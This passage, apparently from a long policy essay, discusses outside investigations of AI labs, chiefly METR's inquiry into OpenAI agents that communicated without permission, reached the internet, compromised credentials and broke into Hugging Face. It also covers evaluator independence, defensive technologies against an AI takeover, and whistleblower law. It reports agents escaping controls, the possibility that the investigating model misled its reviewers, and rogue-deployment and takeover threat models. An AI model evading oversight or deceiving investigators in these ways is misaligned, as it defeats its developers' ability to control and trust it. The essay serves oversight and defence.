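METR was unusually well prepared to investigate. On 28 July it published a list of questions that an outside investigation of such an incident should answer. It reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, and that evening Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood began work on OpenAI's premises. The agreement covered seven questions, six of which closely resembled ones on METR's list. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

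The investigators planned to spend two days there but spent six. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI provided a much more complete set, bringing the total to about 1,300. Greenblatt later wrote that their understanding "shifted greatly" during the final visit. Any group in a similar position should ask early how the company chose the records it shared, and request a sample that the company didn't choose.

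They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run experiments on the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from accessing that model.

The investigators couldn't have read all the material themselves. If a typical transcript had five million tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 3.75 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read it. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours between them. The investigators therefore used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI to have AI agents do most of the reading. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. The AI missed a large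 amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model doing the reading was also one of the two involved in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Using another company's model for some of the reading would have reduced this risk, if OpenAI had allowed it.

METR's report doesn't judge OpenAI's oversight, because the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. But it does describe how OpenAI began a security investigation on 5 July after an outage, paused some evaluations, fixed a vulnerability and let experiments restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were again communicating without permission.

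Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's response, including the warnings it missed, comes from the company's own report, which METR neither saw before publication nor checked. Jackson and Ford trace the missed warnings back to late May, when an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission.

OpenAI then listed changes, including tighter network protections, regular automated security tests, wider monitoring of models' reasoning and centralised incident response. The break-in itself probably prompted most of them. METR's clearest contribution was establishing what the agents were trying to do. The August investigation may also have made it easier for OpenAI to accept outside testing of its monitoring in October. That testing covered some of what the agreement had excluded.

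### What evaluators get to see and publish

METR's engagements with labs vary greatly in length, access and control over the results:

| Engagement | People and time | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of OpenAI's safety experiments on an open model, 2025 | Not stated | Methods and results of the experiments | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | 3 people, 6 days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, agents' messages, 9 researchers | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
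| Review of Anthropic's misalignment report, October 2026 | 3 authors | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| Pace of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | Extensive internal data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |

A company's right to control publication doesn't always compromise a review. METR (2025) worked under a nondisclosure agreement for the first of these reviews, but still produced 17 recommendations for OpenAI. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic used neither its veto nor its right to redact. However, readers wouldn't have seen the review if Anthropic had vetoed it.

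METR is small compared with the labs but better funded than most groups in this field. In the six months to August 2026 it raised about $71 million in commitments. It took no payment from OpenAI or Anthropic for the two longer investigations, although both companies gave it free use of their models. Irregular, the security company that worked with RAND on priorities, instead sells security testing to AI companies, and it announced $80 million from investors in 2025. A three-person group without donors or paying clients would struggle to sustain an eleven-week investigation.

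*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes Anthropic's new arrangements. The company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Evaluators must have relevant expertise and hold no equity in Anthropic.

Small groups with access to a lab's secrets are responsible for protecting them, and may underestimate that responsibility. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models, and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they got no sensitive information. A group that can't protect a lab's secrets should ask to work only on the lab's premises and computers, even if that is inconvenient.

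### Independence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some lab employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This last point undermines Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

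METR's account of the Hugging Face investigation supports part of this criticism. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they wrote that this affected judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions. They were honest to disclose this, and they stand by their conclusions, but investigators with a legal right to enter would have had much less reason to worry about future invitations.

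On the other hand, METR has been willing to disagree with a lab in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from July's models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Neither review required Anthropic to cancel a release, so they don't show what would happen if much more were at stake.

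Anthropic redacted most of the evidence about the pace of its research that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

Comparing Anthropic's public and private reports shows why outside access is still worth having. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was only narrowly defensible, and nobody outside the company would have known that without METR.

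A small group assessing an AI company can protect some of its independence by agreeing on terms before it sees any of the company's material. It should insist on the right to publish the scope of its assessment, to say whether the company removed anything important from the report, and to state that it disagrees with the company even if it can't disclose why. It could also ask for a second evaluator, perhaps a government institute, to read the unredacted report. If the company refuses all of this, the group may still do some good by advising it privately, but shouldn't let the company call that advice an independent assessment.

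Access also depends on employees feeling free to talk to outside groups. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

### Whether outside testing lends labs credibility

A company can name an evaluator in a press release, and few readers will check what the evaluator examined. After the Hugging Face incident, readers could easily have believed that METR had approved OpenAI's safeguards, although its investigation did not cover them. Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Such an arrangement could also make legislators see less need for compulsory inspections.

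METR has denied being an auditor, partly because it didn't want people to think it officially oversaw the labs and would tell the public about anything alarming. Such denials are sensible, but evaluators should put them in the first paragraph of a report and repeat them to journalists.

Outside testing has produced information that labs weren't publishing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes. A minimal deployment falls far short of a lab takeover, but a company that only wanted to reassure people would be unlikely to commission this result. Campaigners for compulsory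 inspections can also cite it as evidence.

The objection is strongest when the scope is narrow, the company controls publication and the findings are favourable. An evaluator in that position can reduce the harm by publishing a list of what it asked to see but wasn't shown. Cotra thinks nobody should have to depend on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily, which suggests evaluators can accept limited access while openly arguing for a law that would replace it.

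### The auditor deadline of 31 December 2026

If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord wanted an audit team the size of METR's at Anthropic (2.5 full-time people), together they would need about 15 full-time people by the end of December, all with rare skills and no shares in the company they audit. METR can't supply them all, and consultancies such as Accenture are likely to take much of the work.

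A three-person group would therefore do better to offer to check one control thoroughly than to try to audit a whole lab. For example, it could receive log fingerprints from all six companies every hour and recompute the chains, or run an unannounced shutdown exercise at each company twice a year. A larger auditor could include the group's results in its own report, which would also give the group access it might not get by itself.

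Auditors hired in December will start work before the minimum standards for technical controls are due. The weeks in between are a good time to offer a written test for compute accounting or log storage, because an auditor who has to examine these controls will need one. A group that has already piloted its measure can supply the test and evidence that it works.

Groups will have to choose between building a given system and auditing it. If the people who designed a lab's one-way log also certify it, they have a reason to overlook its faults. Two small groups could instead test each other's designs, provided they aren't close friends and don't share an office.

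The deadline may also lead companies to offer rushed contracts on poor terms. A small group that badly needs the money will find it hard to refuse one on 30 December, so it should write down its minimum terms now. But an evaluator will rarely have more bargaining power than just before a deadline that the companies also have to meet.

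## Small companies that build defences

A company that cleans indoor air or repairs software can make the later steps of an AI takeover harder without any lab's consent or cooperation, whereas an outside evaluator needs a lab's consent to see anything.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, calls this approach d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) proposes speeding up technology while favouring inventions that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers. The protection also shouldn't depend on a central authority, because that authority may itself be the danger. Buterin wants defences that work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", an assumption that would probably be false after a lab takeover.

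An air filter easily passes this test, since nobody can use one to infect people. Software that finds security flaws is more doubtful because attackers can use it too. Identity checks on people who rent processors also raise doubts, because they give more power to whoever runs the checks.

### Cleaner air

An AI system attempting a covert takeover might release an engineered virus. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) argues that cleaning indoor air is an especially good defence against this threat. The most contagious diseases tend to spread through the air, and people spend about 90% of their time indoors. Air cleaning also works before anyone has noticed an outbreak or knows which virus to expect.

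The Wells–Riley formula estimates how much clean air helps:

P = 1 − exp(−Iqpt/Q)

P is the chance that a susceptible person in a room becomes infected. I is the number of infected people there, q is the number of quanta each of them breathes out per hour, p is the volume of air a person breathes in per hour, t is the time in hours, and Q is the volume of clean air the room receives per hour. A quantum is a dose that gives a 63% chance of infection.

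Suppose one infected person gives off 10 quanta an hour, and each colleague breathes 0.5 m³ of air an hour for 8 hours. Then Iqpt is 1 × 10 × 0.5 × 8 = 40. With 400 m³ of clean air an hour, each colleague's risk is 1 − exp(−40/400) = 9.5%, and with 4,000 m³ it is 1.0%. Among 50 colleagues, the expected number of infections falls from nearly 5 to 0.5, so an outbreak would probably die out.

Masks reduce the dose directly. The table adds masks to the room with 400 m³ of clean air, and also shows a virus ten times as contagious:

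| Protection | Risk at 10 quanta an hour | Risk at 100 quanta an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m³ of clean air an hour | 9.5% | 63% |
| 4,000 m³ of clean air an hour | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 400 m³, and a mask that lets through 5%, worn all day | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 400 m³, and the same mask worn half the time | 5.1% | 41% |
| 400 m³, and a mask that lets through 20%, worn all day | 2.0% | 18% |

These inputs are illustrative, and the formula assumes that air mixes evenly, so it understates the risk to someone sitting beside the infected person. But it shows that a mediocre mask worn all day protects better than an excellent one worn half the time. A small company should therefore probably work on comfort before filtration. Westover similarly suggests making protective equipment that people could wear almost all the time. Masks also need to survive storage and reuse. CIDRAP's *Washable, light-chargeable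 air filter shows promise for masks and air purifiers* reports that many filters rely on an electrical charge that fades, and that they eventually clog. It describes a material that could avoid both problems.

Clean air can come from outdoors, from a filter, or from ultraviolet light that inactivates viruses. Conventional germicidal lamps have to shine above people's heads because their light harms skin and eyes. Far-UVC lamps, which usually emit light at 222 nanometres, can shine on an occupied room within limits.

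### What the trials found

Trials in real buildings have mostly been disappointing. The largest trial in care homes randomly assigned 91 English homes, with 1,158 participating residents, to receive portable air filters or not for one winter. The University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* reported in July 2026 that the filters made no difference to respiratory infections, antibiotic prescriptions or staff sickness.

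Critics quoted in CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* calculated that the filters cleaned the air in a room only once or twice an hour, while American guidance recommends five times. Staff mostly kept the filters on the lowest setting because of the noise, and a home counted as compliant if it used them at least 20% of the time. One resident kept switching off the nearest filter to save electricity.

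The Wells–Riley formula shows how much running time matters. Suppose a 200 m³ room already gets 400 m³ of clean air an hour, and a filter adds another 200 m³. The risk of infection falls from 9.5% to 6.4% if the filter runs all day, but only to 8.9% if it runs a fifth of the time. A change that small would have been hard to detect in the trial. Low use is still bad news for companies that sell filters, because a filter won't protect people in a pandemic either if they switch it off.

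Conventional ultraviolet light did slightly better. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, by Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in care homes. The homes recorded 3.81 infections per zone in each six-week period with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off (ASCP, *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities*, 2025), a difference that could easily be chance. A later analysis of the whole trial found 0.32 fewer infections a week, but the researchers hadn't chosen it as their main test.

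*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most dramatic result for far-UVC, from a Danish trial. Ten care homes carried on as usual, one had lamps only in its common rooms, and one had lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms. After adjusting for age, infections treated in hospital were 88% lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms, but 31% lower in the home that also had them in bedrooms, a difference that could be chance.

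More lamps should not give a smaller benefit, so something else probably explains much of the 88%. The researchers didn't assign homes at random, and the home with the better result cleaned its common rooms daily while the other cleaned them weekly. At least one author is also affiliated with UV Medico, which made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and knew of only one randomised trial of far-UVC under way in care homes. That trial, *Far-UVC Light Devices in Long-term Care Facilities to Reduce Infections*, covers two facilities, so even a good result would leave some doubt.

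### Safety, cost and makers

A company that sells far-UVC lamps faces much stricter exposure limits in Europe than in the United States. UV Medico gives the daily limit used in Europe as 23 millijoules per square centimetre for both skin and eyes. The American limits are 160 for eyes and 479 for skin. Spread over eight hours, the European limit allows an average of 0.8 microwatts per square centimetre, and the American limit for eyes allows 5.6. The American limit for eyes was 22 until the body that sets it raised it about sevenfold in 2022, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Expanding the focus of UVC light as an infection prevention tool*.

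The safety evidence is stronger for the lower limit. A 36-month study, *Ocular safety of 222-nm far-ultraviolet-c full-room germicidal irradiation*, found no significant eye problems in people whose exposure stayed below the old American limit. *222 nm Far-UVC Light and Skin Health* (2026) found minor DNA damage in human skin samples, and only at high doses. O'Mahoney, Wood and colleagues warn in *Potential harm to the skin from unfiltered krypton chloride 'far-ultraviolet-C' lamps* that lamps without an optical filter may harm skin even below an exposure limit.

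Ozone is probably the greatest safety concern with far-UVC lamps, according to Gavriel Kleinwaks, who works on indoor air at the nonprofit 1Day Sooner. Far-UVC light also sets off chemical reactions that may make indoor air worse. To study this, Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues measured ozone and particles in a small conference room (*Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, 2025). Kleinwaks recommends the lamps only where ventilation is good, and would like a lamp with a built-in ozone scrubber.

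Far-UVC lamps have become much cheaper. The Aerolamp, which uses a design by the nonprofit OSLUV, costs $500, while an earlier comparison assumed $2,500 for a lamp. Kaufman's *Contra Binder on far UVC and filtration* compares the Aerolamp with filters by cost per equivalent air change, which means cleaning a volume of air equal to the room's once an hour. In a 75 m³ room, this cost over five years is $53 for both the Aerolamp and the best filter. But the filter is then so loud that people struggle to talk, and running it at half speed raises the cost to $106.

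Lamps do better in large rooms because the light travels further before it hits a wall. In a 600 m³ room, Kaufman puts the filter at $848 and the lamp at $230, or about $270 after allowing for the lamp dimming. By his estimates, three lamps would add roughly 3,400 m³ of clean air an hour. If the room started with 400 m³ an hour, the risk in the earlier example would fall from 9.5% to about 1.0%, for around $1,550 including electricity.

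However, his estimates use the median of 25 bacteria and viruses. In the smaller room, the estimates for individual microbes ranged from 0.4 to 44 air changes an hour, depending on how easily the light inactivates each one. Nobody knows where an engineered virus would fall in that range. A filter removes particles whatever they carry, so a building that wants protection against an unknown virus should probably have both the light and a filter.

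UV Medico and Mynatek, a company in Oakland, also make lamps. In *Efficacy of a far ultraviolet-C light technology for decontamination of surfaces*, researchers set Mynatek's lamps to switch off whenever their sensors detected someone. This avoids exposing people to the light, but it also means the lamps don't clean the air when people could infect each other.

### Repairing software

An AI system that has escaped its lab may need to break into other computers to get money and processor time, so repairing a security flaw removes one way in.

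AI has made security flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's Mythos model discovered one that had survived 27 years of human review, according to Todd. By mid-November, more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Repairs are not keeping up. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026).

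So only about 4% of those 5,083 flaws were marked as fixed. The ledger may be missing some repairs, and maintainers need time to deal with recent reports, but another company that finds flaws would mostly add to the backlog. If a volunteer maintainer has ten hours a week and needs four hours to confirm, repair and test each reported flaw, they can deal with two and a half reports a week. If a small firm sends a tested repair with each report, and checking it takes one hour, the maintainer can deal with ten.

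The firm also has to choose which flaws to repair first. Clubic reports that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, which would be roughly 1,400 of the year's 100,000. Getting hospitals and power companies to install repairs for these would do more good than repairing all the others. But the percentage reflects what existing attackers do, and an AI system with plenty of processor time might exploit flaws that people don't bother with.

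A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. An engineer states precisely what the program must never do, such as read memory that doesn't belong to it. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program never does this, whatever input it receives, and a small separate program checks every step. Such proofs used to take a huge amount of work. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), one for the core of an operating system took 20 person-years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem have since had Claude write proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs.

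Proofs have another advantage if the AI writing them might be misaligned. A reviewer could easily miss a weakness that the AI had hidden in an ordinary repair. With a proof, people only have to trust the checking program and the statement of what the AI proved. They still need to read that statement carefully, because a proof of memory safety doesn't rule out a badly designed password system, and some of Anthropic's proofs cover only inputs up to a set size. A small company could begin with the software that checks a lab's tamper-evident logs, which is short enough to prove correct and a worthwhile target for attackers.

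### Identity checks on rented compute

Under the identity checks Westover proposes, a company that rents out processors would ask each customer for an identity document or business registration and compare the name on it with the payer's.

Checking customers' identities when they sign up would stop an escaped AI system that has money but no legal identity. It would not stop one that had recruited a person or set up a company to rent processors for it, although it would give investigators a name. It also would not stop a system that took over an honest customer's account, and AI agents already compromised credentials in the Hugging Face incident. The rental company should therefore check again when a customer's use changes sharply, for instance when someone who normally rents two processors asks for 200.

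Most customers that a check flags will be innocent. Suppose a company has 100,000 customers, five of whom work for an escaped AI system. A check that catches 80% of those five and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers would catch four and flag about 1,000 others. The company therefore needs a quick second check, such as a video call, before it cuts anyone off.

The United States came fairly close to requiring cloud providers to check their customers' identities. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained certain large AI models. The department had not adopted the rule more than a year later, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement. Even the full proposal would have missed an AI system that opened an account under an American's name.

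Buterin lists identity checks and surveillance among the harms that badly designed liability rules might cause. Researchers and dissidents can have good reasons not to tell a company who they are, and a store of identity documents attracts thieves. The checks would also cost small providers more per customer. If running them costs $150,000 a year, a provider with 1,000 customers pays $150 for each, while one with a million pays 15 cents. Exempting customers who rent only a few processors would help with both problems, since a large model needs several processors working closely together.

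A small company could reduce these drawbacks further by checking customers once on behalf of many providers. Each provider would learn only that somebody had verified the customer, and the company would release the customer's name if a court ordered it to. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs can already show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, and Buterin notes that some government identity schemes use them. But customers who dislike checks can go to a provider without any, so voluntary adoption would mostly inconvenience honest people until the large providers joined.

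### Whether defences hold against a much more capable AI

A much more capable AI system could presumably get around lamps, repaired software and identity checks. Suppose the covert route to a takeover has three steps (getting compute, recruiting helpers and using a weapon) and the system has a 90% chance of succeeding at each. Its overall chance is 0.9³ = 73%. Defences that cut each chance to 70% would lower the total to 34%. But if the system also has a route that avoids all these defences and works 60% of the time, it will switch to that route, and the defences will lower its chance only from 73% to 60%.

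Westover replies that such measures gain time, especially if AI improves slowly and no decisive new weapon is easy to develop. This is sensible but limited to those cases, and somebody has to use the time. A lamp doesn't detect escaped AI systems, so it is more useful if rental companies and labs are looking for them.

Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his original essay came from AI safety researchers, who argued that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, long before anyone could finish building all these defences. In response, he proposed making people legally liable for harm that AI causes and, if that wasn't enough, creating a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. For instance, large AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week, with no way to approve one machine without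 approving all the others.

So even the leading advocate of d/acc doesn't think defensive products would be enough if superintelligence came soon. This is a reason for small companies to protect a few important places first. The staff of power stations, hospitals and water companies would have to keep working during an attack, and supplying them with good masks would take far less time than installing new lamps in every office.

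### Finding a buyer and keeping to the purpose

A rough calculation shows why few offices would buy lamps for a pandemic alone. Suppose an office would lose $100,000 in a severe pandemic, which has a 1% chance of happening each year, and lamps would prevent only a tenth of the loss because staff also catch the disease elsewhere. The lamps are then worth 0.01 × $100,000 × 0.10 = $100 a year to the office, but three Aerolamps cost about $310 a year. Suppose colds and flu also cost the office $10,000 a year in sick leave. If the lamps prevented 5% of that, which no trial has shown, they would be worth another $500 a year and the office should buy them.

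Kleinwaks writes that this lack of evidence keeps the far-UVC industry small. Buyers want proof that lamps reduce disease, and researchers need a reliable supplier to get that proof, but suppliers often risk going out of business before a study begins. Government offices told 1Day Sooner that they wanted more excitement from private buyers before paying for research, while private buyers would feel safer with a government standard. Kleinwaks concludes that a company making good, cheap lamps would probably have to run as a nonprofit for a long time.

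Public money may help break this circle. The US government is spending $150 million on technology for clean indoor air, according to SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026). Kleinwaks also suggests that far-UVC lamps might never be worthwhile for most businesses in normal times but still be invaluable in a pandemic, and that governments should stockpile them if so. Founders who want to build defensive companies can get support from def/acc, a programme run by the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and publicised by 80,000 Hours.

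Liability could create buyers without a subsidy. Buterin suggests making owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. Laboratories and data centres would then have a financial reason to buy better security, and their insurers would have a reason to insist on it. No owner could pay for a real catastrophe, though, so the threat would have most effect on owners with a lot to lose.

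A company that finds customers may still drift from its purpose. People who buy an air filter for pollen may prefer a quiet one that moves too little air to stop a virus. Customers may pay a software firm more for impressive lists of flaws than for repairs, and a company that checks identities may be tempted to sell the information it collects. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* similarly objects that the whole approach relies on people continuing to build only defensive technology, even though incentives often shape a culture.

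Founders can make drift from a company's original purpose easier to notice by choosing one figure that reflects that purpose and publishing it every year. A filter company could publish how much clean air its product delivers at a noise level people will tolerate all day, and a software firm could publish the number of repairs that users have installed. OSLUV and Aerolamp suggest another safeguard, which is for a nonprofit to keep the lamp's design and test results public so that somebody else can go on making it if the company that sells it fails or loses interest.

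## Reporting danger, resigning or staying

Suppose an engineer's compute records have shown 2,000 unexplained processor-hours a day for three weeks, and her manager keeps saying a meter must be faulty. She can report this through the company's internal channel, then to its board, a regulator, an outside evaluator or the press, and finally resign. Most people should take these steps in roughly that order, because the later ones are harder to undo.

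The later steps also require better evidence. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the missing hours come from a rogue deployment, an internal report is worthwhile, because checking it would take somebody a day or two. A public accusation on the same evidence would be wrong 19 times out of 20, and a false accusation would make the next engineer's warning easier to dismiss. She should first test the meter by running a job of known size, which takes an afternoon and may settle the matter.

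If it doesn't, she should write a dated note of what she saw, what she inferred from it, whom she told and what they said. She shouldn't copy the logs to a personal laptop, because that would give the company a good reason to dismiss her. Before she tells anyone outside the company, and preferably before she makes a formal complaint, she should see a lawyer who represents employees, because the company's lawyers act for the company. Charities such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative offer free legal and technical advice, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

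### Inside the company

An internal report can work faster than any other kind because it reaches people who could stop a suspicious computing job the same day. It also creates a record that the company knew about the danger.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports of catastrophic danger. Under the text published by FindLaw, the company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on what it is doing about the matter. It must also share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report. This makes it harder for a middle manager to bury a warning. But if only three people can read the compute accounts, the company can probably guess who sent an anonymous report about them.

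LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" to believe it. Someone who reports an honest hunch may therefore have no claim if her name gets out and her employer retaliates. The dated note would help her show reasonable cause.

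Executives can also read a warning and do nothing. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report of 29 September 2026 that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. An employee should therefore ask for a reply by a set date and decide beforehand what to do if none comes.

The next step is the board or its safety committee, which can overrule the executives. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee originally included its chief executive, Sam Altman, and several senior staff, which made it poorly suited to hearing complaints about them. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, reported that Altman had left the committee and that it would become independent and gain new powers, including the power to delay a release. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*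 names the new chair as Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Because directors meet rarely and can't investigate much themselves, a complaint to a board should ask for one decision, such as an independent check of the meters within a week.

Going to the board can put an employee's job at risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, sent board members a memo about weak security, and the company fired him in 2024. The official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said the company told him the security memo was why he was fired rather than just warned. OpenAI later denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI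 fired a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time.

Whichever account is right, the document he had shared made the company's case much easier to argue. Anyone planning to complain about their employer should first stop breaking its rules on confidential material, even if most of their colleagues ignore them.

### Dangers that break no law

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but a lab can run a serious risk of an AI takeover without breaking any law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as an example. It is unclear whether American law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the break-in and warned a government body. No single federal law covers all private-sector whistleblowers, and the existing laws mostly concern particular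 kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against investors.

SB 53 fills part of this gap. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an AI system helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

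An escape that led to a takeover would be big enough to qualify, but it is less clear how likely it has to be. Nobody knows whether a court would call a 1% chance of a takeover "foreseeable and material", and the employee would find out only after losing her job. The words "single incident" might also exclude a takeover in which people gradually handed power to AI systems until they could no longer take it back.

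This protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That could mean everyone who works on information security or just a few people on the safety team. It excludes contractors and outside evaluators, and might well exclude the engineer with the unexplained hours.

An earlier draft was much broader. A California Legislature analysis describes it as protecting both employees and contractors. In the first week of September 2025, shortly before the final vote, amendments narrowed who could report and what. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) compares the result with laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect any employee or contractor who reports any safety hazard. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, told Winshell he couldn't recall the details of the late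 changes, and his staff didn't explain who had asked for them.

The narrower version has defenders, including one of the bill's sponsors. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI told the San Francisco Public Press, which published the investigation, that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly. He also thought the labs had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable argument for restricting whom people may tell, but a weaker one for restricting who may report to the attorney general, who doesn't compete with the labs.

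SB 53 covers reports of a danger even before any harm occurs, and it requires reasonable cause rather than proof. Winshell therefore goes too far when he describes it as protecting people only once harm has occurred, unless they can accurately predict a catastrophe. Any employee, not just those this provision covers, can also report a violation of any law, including SB 53 itself. A large developer breaks SB 53 if it fails to follow its own published safety framework, misleads the public about catastrophic risks or doesn't report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days.

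One kind of critical safety incident is especially relevant to a lab takeover. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It counts even if nobody is harmed. An employee who knows that her company found such a model and told nobody can report this as a violation, whatever her job title.

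She should therefore read her company's framework before writing to a regulator. If it commits the company to investigating unexplained processor use, ignoring 2,000 unexplained processor-hours a day may break that commitment and therefore the law. She would be protected if she wrote that the company is not doing what its framework requires, but might not be if she wrote only that it is ignoring a danger.

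### Retaliation and what it costs a company

It is hard to prove why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case from January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to these complaints and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

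SB 53 makes such disputes easier for the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would discourage her colleagues from reporting dangers.

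Lawyers seem to disagree about what a whistleblower could win. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists damages, court orders and legal fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for not providing compensatory and punitive damages, and predicts long and expensive lawsuits. LawAI puts the state's fine for retaliation at up to $10,000. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, SB 53's threshold for a large company, takes in that much in under 11 minutes. A lawsuit and its publicity would probably deter a lab far more than the fine.

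### New York, Washington and Europe

New York's general whistleblower law already covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" and does not set a threshold of 50 deaths. A lab employee in New York may therefore be better protected than one doing the same job in San Francisco.

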